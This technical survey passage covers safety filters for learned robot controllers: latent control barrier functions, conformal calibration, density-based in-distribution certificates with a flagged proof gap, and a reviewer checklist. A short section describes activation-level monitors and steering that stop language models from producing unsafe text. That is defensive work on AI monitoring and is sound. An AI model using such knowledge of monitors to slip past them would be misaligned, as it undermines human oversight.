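### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that hands control to a safety policy may prevent failure but still keep the agent from completing its task. In principle, the reachability value can also serve as a control barrier function, so that the filter makes only small changes to the proposed action. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain why this had not worked well in latent space and propose LatentCBF.

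The filter uses a function Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. It permits actions whose Q is at least a fixed fraction of the value under the safety policy, which picks the safest action. If that value is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.9, an action needs Q ≥ 0.45 (ignoring a small safety allowance). The filter then picks the permitted action most similar to the proposed one.

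This requires Q to vary gradually. A failure classifier typically gives nearly the same high score to every safe state and drops sharply at the boundary. The value function inherits this shape, so almost all actions look equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues relate the two with Lipschitz constants, which measure the steepest slope of a function. If L_ℓ, L_V and L_f are the constants of the margin, the value function and the dynamics, and γL_f < 1, then

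L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }.

For γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the value function can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin. The inequality proves that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value function, but not that it is necessary, which is what Nakamura and colleagues conclude. The inequality also doesn't cover systems in which nearby states move apart quickly. The earlier example x' = 1.1x + a meets the condition only for γ below about 0.91.

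A gradient penalty smooths the margin ℓ without requiring more detailed labels. It pushes the slope of ℓ towards a chosen value at points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states. On a simulated car, the penalty reduced the largest change in ℓ within one time step from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier remained as accurate.

The other problem is the training data for Q. The reinforcement learning algorithm trains Q mostly on actions from the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The filter then has to evaluate the actions of a task controller that does grasp it, so the safety function itself faces the mismatch between training and deployment that the filter is supposed to protect against. LatentCBF therefore takes half of the training rollouts from a task-oriented policy.

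Nakamura and colleagues showed the effect in the Skittles task, running 60 trials per filter from three starting arrangements with a controller that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier constraint without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
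| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than the unfiltered controller. LatentCBF turned most of the spills into safe lifts. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a version trained without the task policy's data still spilled in 20% of trials.

The filter scores 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds because it evaluates Q directly. Running the world model for each candidate exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates. Some of the remaining failures to lift happened because the filter had pushed the robot into situations that were new to the task controller. LatentCBF does not prevent this because it constrains only labelled failures. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee.

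### Adjusting to prediction errors as they appear

Disagreement fails as a warning when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that drives 1.5 times faster than usual in a slippery zone absent from the training data. Because the images and steering commands still looked familiar, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. A density check on the same inputs would also miss the change, because only the dynamics had changed.

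Their filter instead measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the robot's next image. The filter draws a ball around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value anywhere in it. Large recent errors make the ball bigger, so the filter intervenes earlier.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. At each step, the radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors so far, and α_t changes according to

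α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use a target of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A miss lowers α_t by 0.04, for example from 0.20 to 0.16, so the next radius is the 84th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. A step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss. A cap q_max, computed beforehand from held-out trajectories, keeps the ball from growing without limit.

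The coverage guarantee concerns only how often the error exceeds the capped radius. Over a trajectory of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ).

α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used to compute the cap. In the simulated arm experiment they were 0.1 and 0.05, so the bound is 0.3 + 17/T and holds with probability at least 95%. For 100 steps, it allows errors outside the ball on up to 47% of the steps. For fewer than 25 steps, it exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

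The guarantee does not bound the probability of a failure. A single miss at the wrong moment may cause one, and the value function may be wrong even inside the ball, because it was learned from the same faulty world model. The cap also requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, an assumption the adaptive method alone avoids because its limit on misses holds for any sequence of errors. A slippery floor breaks this condition, and the filter's own interventions may too.

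In experiments, Cao and Bansal's filter responded in situations where other filters did not. A simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the ordinary world model, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When they delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

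Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. With delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. It can react to an error only after observing it, and it isn't designed to keep the robot in familiar states.

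A ball in latent space may also contain points that correspond to no physical situation, which can make the filter too cautious. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) presents LUCID, a method that restricts the search to plausible outcomes. During training, an imaginary opponent may replace the model's prediction with a worse one, provided that the replacement stays statistically close to the original and an OOD detector accepts the resulting state. Conformal prediction determines the limits of this set of allowed replacements. LUCID thus uses OOD detection to remove unfamiliar states from the dangers to plan for, the opposite of its role in UNISafe. On a physical arm, the resulting safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

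### Filters for language models

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, treating the network's internal activations as the latent state and each new token (a word or part of one) as a time step. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) introduces BRT-Align, which computes a backward reachable tube, the set of latent states from which generation leads to unsafe text. A monitor can then stop the model before unsafe text appears, or steer it towards a safe continuation. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers of hidden states as control barrier functions and combines several of them without changing the model's weights. Its guarantees hold only if the learned barriers match the intended definition of safety.

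A plain barrier condition still lets generation come arbitrarily close to the boundary of the safe set. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore enforce a minimum distance from the toxicity boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions on the network and the toxicity classifier, generation always keeps this distance if it starts far enough inside the safe set. They illustrate the method on a small transformer.

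All three methods define failure as harmful text, not as text or actions for which the model had little training data. These criteria differ because toxic sentences may be common in the training data, and a harmless but unusual sequence of commands may lead an agent into a situation where its next choice is unreliable. Nobody appears to have published a filter that keeps a language-model agent in familiar situations by predicting the data density of the states its actions would lead to.

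A language model's next-token probabilities would not be enough for such a filter. They are conditioned on the context, which corresponds to P(a | s), and do not measure how rare the context itself is. Almost every long context is unique. For an agent that uses software tools, the filter would also need a model of how the tools respond, because their output becomes part of the next state.

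## What the guarantee covers and how to check it

A designer who says a controller stays in-distribution may be relying on the theorem about an exact G, on an error bound for a learned G, or on test runs. The theorem gives the strongest guarantee, but no trained network computes G exactly. The error bound covers imperfect training but requires further assumptions. Test runs show how often one controller failed on particular tasks from particular starting states.

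### What the theorem leaves to the controller

From a certified pair, a suitable action exists at every step, but the controller must check G each time to choose it. If G is exact, at least one action always passes this check, but with a learned G, an action may pass and lead to a state where every action fails. The theorem does not cover an agent outside the certified set.

### The error bound for a learned G

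Kang and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the training. It starts from G = E and runs for K rounds, each of which fits a new function to the backup of the previous one. Let ε_ls be the largest average fitting error in any round, where the average weights each pair by its density P. Let Ĝ_K be the result and Ĝ* the function that exact discounted backups would produce from the density model E. Proposition 8.2 of their paper states that

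average of |Ĝ_K − Ĝ*| ≤ R ε_ls / (1 − γ) + γᴷ max |E − Ĝ*|.

The last term comes from the starting function and shrinks with more rounds, to 0.7% of its original size after 500 rounds at γ = 0.99. The other term adds up the fitting errors. Each backup multiplies earlier errors by at most γ, so the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one round, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

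Kang and colleagues define R, the system's recoverability, as the largest factor by which the density can rise between a recorded pair and any later pair the agent can reach. In the two-branch example, an agent at the sparse right end can jump from 3 to −3 with the untried action −6 and then stand still. This raises the density from 1/800 to 1/8, so R = 100.

A small average error can hide a large error at a single pair. If a pair has probability 0.01, an average error of 0.1 allows an error of 10 there. Proposition 8.5 covers this worst case by dividing the average error by c. Suppose E differs from the true −log P by at most ε_p at every pair, and the agent takes an action with Ĝ(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c. After enough training rounds, for every t there is a sequence of actions with

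log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ [log c − R ε_ls exp(ε_p) / (c(1 − γ))] − ε_p.

The factor γ⁻ᵗ comes from discounting. The learned function limits γᵗE, so E itself can be γ⁻ᵗ times larger at step t. The table shows the lowest density that the bound permits for c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, assuming perfect training and density estimation.

| Step | Lowest permitted density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.0005 |
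| 100 | 0.0000034 |
| 200 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

At step 100, the bound permits a density near 3.4 in a million, about 2,900 times lower than the threshold. With R = 10 and ε_ls = 0.001, the error term is 10 × 0.001 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 100. The bound then permits a density of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ from the start, so it gives no useful information at any step.

For the error term to do no more than halve the permitted density at step 0, ε_ls would have to be below about 7 millionths. Kang and colleagues also quote a standard result on how ε_ls shrinks with the number of transitions N. Its main term is

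12 E_max √(ln(|𝒢|²K/δ)) / √N,

where E_max is the highest E at any pair that can occur, |𝒢| is the number of functions the network can represent, and δ is the chosen probability that the result fails. Even with E_max = 4.6 and the square root of the logarithm as small as 1, reaching 7 millionths takes about 6 × 10¹³ transitions. The hopper data had 8.5 million. These are worst-case figures, and a network may do far better, but the evidence for that has to come from tests.

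Going from an average error to an error at one pair also requires P to be a probability, as in the two-branch example. For a continuous density, Kang and colleagues can only limit how much of the distribution has a large error. With the same R, ε_ls and γ, up to a fifth of the distribution may have an error of 5 or more. All three of their simulated tasks have continuous states and actions.

### A gap in the proof

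The printed proof uses R in the wrong direction. It replaces P(s₀, a₀) with R · P(s_t, a_t), which is valid only if R limits how far the density can fall along a path, but R is defined as a limit on how far it can rise.

In the two-branch example, suppose the density model gives every untried pair E = 20, and the network fits all recorded pairs perfectly in every round but outputs 1.5 for the untried step left from state 1. The average fitting error is zero because that pair has density zero. By Proposition 8.2, the error in G should then disappear as the rounds continue. But the backup at (0, +1) uses the 1.5 and returns 2.08 every time, while the correct value at γ = 0.99 is 6.49. Since (0, +1) has probability 1/8, the average error never drops below 0.55.

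Reversing the ratio in the definition would fix this step, but R would then be infinite whenever the agent can reach a pair with density zero, and the bound would not limit the error. A useful bound needs some control over the network's values at untried actions. The conservative training term is meant to provide this, but the propositions do not include it. The numbers above therefore come from the bound as printed, and the actual error can exceed them.

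### The version without a discount

With γ = 1, the permitted density no longer falls with time. Kang and colleagues allow this if, after some number of steps K_fin, the system always reaches states where G and E differ by no more than a small amount ε_fin. The bound becomes

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ log c − (R K_fin ε_ls + ε_fin) exp(ε_p) / c − ε_p.

With c = 0.01, R = 10, K_fin = 20, ε_ls = 0.001 and no other errors, the guarantee permits a density as low as about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at every step. This limit is still far too low to be useful, but it does not get worse over a long run.

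The condition has to hold however the agent acts, and Kang and colleagues expect mainly stable systems to meet it. The earlier example x' = 1.1x + a with random recordings doesn't. An agent can hold the state at 2 indefinitely and then take the action 0. That action is as common as any in the data, so E is at its minimum E₀, but G is higher by 2.42 because of what the next state requires.

A further result bounds the gap between a planner's predicted reward and the reward it receives. It assumes the model's reward error at a state-action pair is at most ε_r/√P. For ε_r = 0.01, a run of 100 steps and no other errors, the result applies only if c is at least 0.23, and at most four state-action pairs can have a probability that high.

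### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes are random, the regression learns an average over them. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with G = 2.08 and a 10% chance of leading to one with G = 6.68. The learned value is 2.54. At c = 1/20 the limit on G is 3.00, so the controller permits the action, although one attempt in ten leads to a state from which the agent can't maintain the required density. Over ten attempts, the probability of reaching such a state at least once is 65%.

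The agent also has to observe the full state. Kang and colleagues extend the analysis to partial observations by adding an error term for how much observations of the same underlying state can vary. The extra term loosens the bound further and can't restore information the sensors never recorded.

An error in the density carries over directly to the guarantee. If E is too low by 1, the true density can be 2.7 times lower than the controller's estimate. The bound assumes a limit on this error at every state-action pair, which nobody can check for a flow in fifteen dimensions. The paper's appendix states a weaker version, in which errors can be larger in a fraction δ_p of the state-action space and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ_p. That probability would be correct if the agent's pairs were drawn uniformly at random from the space. But a planner that compares 1,024 candidates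 at each of 1,000 steps examines about a million pairs and favours those that look best, so it can find the pairs with larger errors far more often than a random draw would.

Changed dynamics can make a familiar state unpredictable. Suppose the recordings contain thousands of approaches to a junction in which the car brakes from 50 km/h at a distance of 20 metres. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it stops within about 14 metres. On new ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs nearly 100 metres. If the controller's state does not include friction, the position, speed and braking command are as common in the data as on the dry road, so P and G have the same values even though the car will slide through the junction.

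A high-density state can also be dangerous even when its outcome is predictable. Suppose a team records 1,000 drone flights of 400 steps each. In 300 of them the drone crashes halfway, and the recorder keeps running while it lies on the ground with its motors off. This one state-action pair then makes up 15% of the data. The drone can stay there forever, so the pair is in the certified set for every c up to 0.15. Flying involves many different states, each with a much lower density. The policy that minimises G would therefore crash the drone rather than keep it flying whenever it could reach a crash.

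The hand-made labels in the hopper and lander data avoid some of this problem, as does Castañeda and colleagues' requirement that all demonstrations be safe. Both require someone to decide what counts as failure, because common accidents can have as high a density as common successes.

### How a filter invalidates its own calibration

A conformal threshold may stop being valid once a filter uses it to change the agent's actions, because the agent then visits different states. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for control barrier functions with an imperfect model in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*.

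Their filter demands some extra room to allow for model error. If f̂ is the model's prediction of dx/dt, the filter permits an action a only if

∇h(x) · f̂(x, a) + κh(x) ≥ r‖∇h(x)‖.

The system stays safe on every run in which the model error never exceeds the margin r. An engineer could record many runs, take the largest model error in each, and use conformal prediction to set r from these maxima. But changing r can change the errors, because r determines which actions the filter permits.

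An example from the paper shows how badly this can go wrong. A state x starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and is safe as long as x ≥ 0. The model is dx/dt = a, but the true system follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)a, so the model has the wrong sign for the action's effect. The calibration runs always use a = −0.3, which raises x in the true system, so every run is safe. The model error is (2 + x)|a|, which stays small because the action is small. Over two seconds, 90% of the runs have errors of at most 1.34, and the engineer sets r to this value.

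With κ = 0.5, the filter now requires a ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. At x = 0.5 it sets a = 1.09, which the model predicts will move the system away from danger. The true system moves towards danger, and the model error is 2.7, twice the margin. The filtered system leaves the safe set within the two seconds with probability 1, although every calibration run was safe.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by updating the controller in small steps and adding an allowance for each change:

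1. Run the current controller, with margin r, from many random starting states.
2. Compute a conformal threshold q from the largest model error on each run.
3. Choose the smallest new margin r' that satisfies r' ≥ q + b|r' − r|.
4. Repeat with the new controller.

The constant b limits how much a run's largest error can change when the margin changes by one unit. If r = 2, q = 1.6 and b = 0.3, the new margin is 1.69. The 0.09 added to q covers the shift from the old controller to the new one, so the guarantee applies before the new controller has run.

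The method needs at least 150 runs in each round to guarantee, with 95% confidence over the calibration data, that each run fails with probability at most 10%. With 200 runs, the threshold is the 198th smallest error, whereas a plain 90% quantile would be the 180th.

The guarantee also requires a value for b. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the model and the controller, and it grows exponentially with the length of a run. Their formula for r' works only if b is below 1, and their proof that the margins stabilize requires b below 1/3. The initial controller may be unsafe, so the first round of data collection can include real failures.

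In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was for 90% of runs to have model errors within the margin. Calibrating once achieved this in 66.8% of runs, recalibrating every round without the allowance in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. None of the three had a collision, so missing the target had no visible effect on safety there. On a pendulum, a single calibration was enough.

Applying the method to an LDM would mean using the highest E on a run in place of the largest model error. This is harder because E can jump when a small change in the actions takes the agent outside the data distribution, and then no finite b exists. A designer can still collect new runs with the filter on and check how often E exceeds the threshold. This measures the shift for the current filter but gives no guarantee for the next version.

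### Limiting the shift by feedback

A controller can also limit distribution shift by correcting the system's motion in real time. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) compares a real system with a nominal one, the known model without the unknown forces and noise. A planner designs for the nominal system, and a fast feedback loop estimates the effect of the unknown terms from the measured state and compensates for them.

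The guarantee limits the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the real and nominal states at each time. This distance measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the real robot is always 5 cm to the right of the nominal one, the distance is 5 cm. The designer can compute the limit in advance, so a planner can keep the nominal robot far enough from obstacles to allow for the difference.

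The Wasserstein distance has an order p, and higher orders penalise large deviations more. If the distance is at most w and the distributions are optimally matched, the real and nominal states are at least d apart with probability at most (w/d)ᵖ. Suppose w = 0.1 metres and the nominal robot always stays at least 0.5 metres inside the region that the data covers. The real robot is then outside that region with probability at most 4% for p = 2, or 0.16% for p = 4. These bounds apply at any single time, so the chance of leaving at some point during a run may be higher.

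Unlike the LDM, L1-DRAC needs no learning for its guarantee and tolerates random disturbances, including unknown ones that grow with the state. The guarantee requires that the nominal system is stable without noise, that there are limits on how fast the unknown terms can grow, and that the designer knows how the control input affects the system. These assumptions cover a gust of wind but not ice, which changes what the brakes do.

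L1-DRAC also keeps the system near its nominal behaviour, even if that leads to sparse data. If the nominal agent takes the right-hand branch in the two-branch example, good feedback will make the real agent follow it to the sparse end. A planner could use an LDM to choose a nominal path that stays within dense data by some margin, and L1-DRAC's feedback could then keep the real system close to that path.

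Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine the feedback with a learned policy in a similar way. They point out that even a policy that imitates an expert perfectly can reach unfamiliar states because of model errors and disturbances. One layer of their controller, TaSIL, trains the policy so that its own small errors do not build up. The layer below, L1-DRAC, handles model errors and disturbances without changing the policy's training.

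### Checking a learned certificate

A designer can try to prove that a trained function meets the required conditions, however it was trained. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does this for barrier functions learned from recordings of safe expert behavior. It assumes that the dynamics are known and that the action affects them linearly. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to imperfect models with known error bounds. The conditions for a valid barrier function depend on how densely the data covers the region and on Lipschitz constants.

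Proofs of this kind involve checking a condition at many sample points and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. Let q(x) be the margin by which the condition holds at x, negative if the condition is violated. If q has Lipschitz constant L and every point x in the region is within a distance ρ of some sample, then q(x) is at most Lρ below its value at the nearest sample. So if q ≥ Lρ at every sample, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

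The number of samples grows quickly with the dimension. With 20 points per axis, a two-dimensional region needs 400 points. The hopper's twelve state dimensions need 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵. At a million checks per second, checking them all would take about 130 years, and including the three action dimensions would multiply that time by 8,000.

The gaps between samples also grow with dimension. If each axis runs from 0 to 1, a point can be up to 0.035 from the nearest sample in two dimensions and up to 0.087 in twelve. For L = 10, the condition must then hold at every sample by a margin of 0.87 instead of 0.35. The method also fails if the system has no finite Lipschitz constant, for instance when a robot's foot strikes the ground. Estimates of L from the samples tend to be too low, because the steepest slope may lie between samples.

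A maximal LDM is especially hard to verify this way because it leaves no margin. In the one-dimensional system with random recordings, the strongest dense action at the edge of the set, x = 1, only holds the state where it is, so q = 0 and a sample there fails the check at any spacing. From x = 0.5, the same action brings the state to 0.45, which leaves a margin of 0.05. A designer who wants a proof therefore has to use a smaller set than the largest one.

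Castañeda and colleagues note that the method of Robey, Lindemann and colleagues does not apply to high-dimensional observations such as images, and that its procedure for finding the edge of the data does not scale to large datasets. For such systems, random testing is the practical alternative. If 10,000 random certified pairs all lead to a state with another certified action, the true share of exceptions is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to pairs sampled in the same way, and a planner does not choose its pairs at random.

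### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Look for failures in the recordings, and for long stretches recorded after a failure. Otherwise the certified set may contain the crashed drone.
2. Repeat the same action from the same observed state. If the outcomes differ, the learned G may average a rare bad outcome away, or the sensors may be missing something that matters.
3. Compare the density estimate with held-out data near the pairs that the planner actually selects. An error too rare to appear in a uniform sample can still attract a planner.
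4. Search the untried actions at recorded states for low values of G. One such value at state 1 was enough to hide the sparse end of the right branch, even with a perfect fit to the data.
5. Follow permitted actions forward and count how often the network then rejects every action. The theorem excludes this only for an exact G.
6. Put the actual c, γ, fitting error and run length into any error bound. At c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the printed bound was already useless with a fitting error of 0.001.
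7. If the designers claim a formal proof, ask how many samples it used, how they obtained the Lipschitz constant, and how much room the condition had at the edge of the set. A sparse grid or an underestimated constant can leave violations between the samples.
8. Run the controller with the filter switched on and recompute the calibration from those runs. In the backwards-model example, every calibration run was safe and every filtered run failed.
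9. On the same runs, count departures from D_c separately from crashes and other failures. In the maze, the absence of collisions concealed a loss of calibration.
10. Compare predicted and observed next states throughout deployment, and test what the controller does when they disagree. On the icy road, neither P nor G gives any warning.
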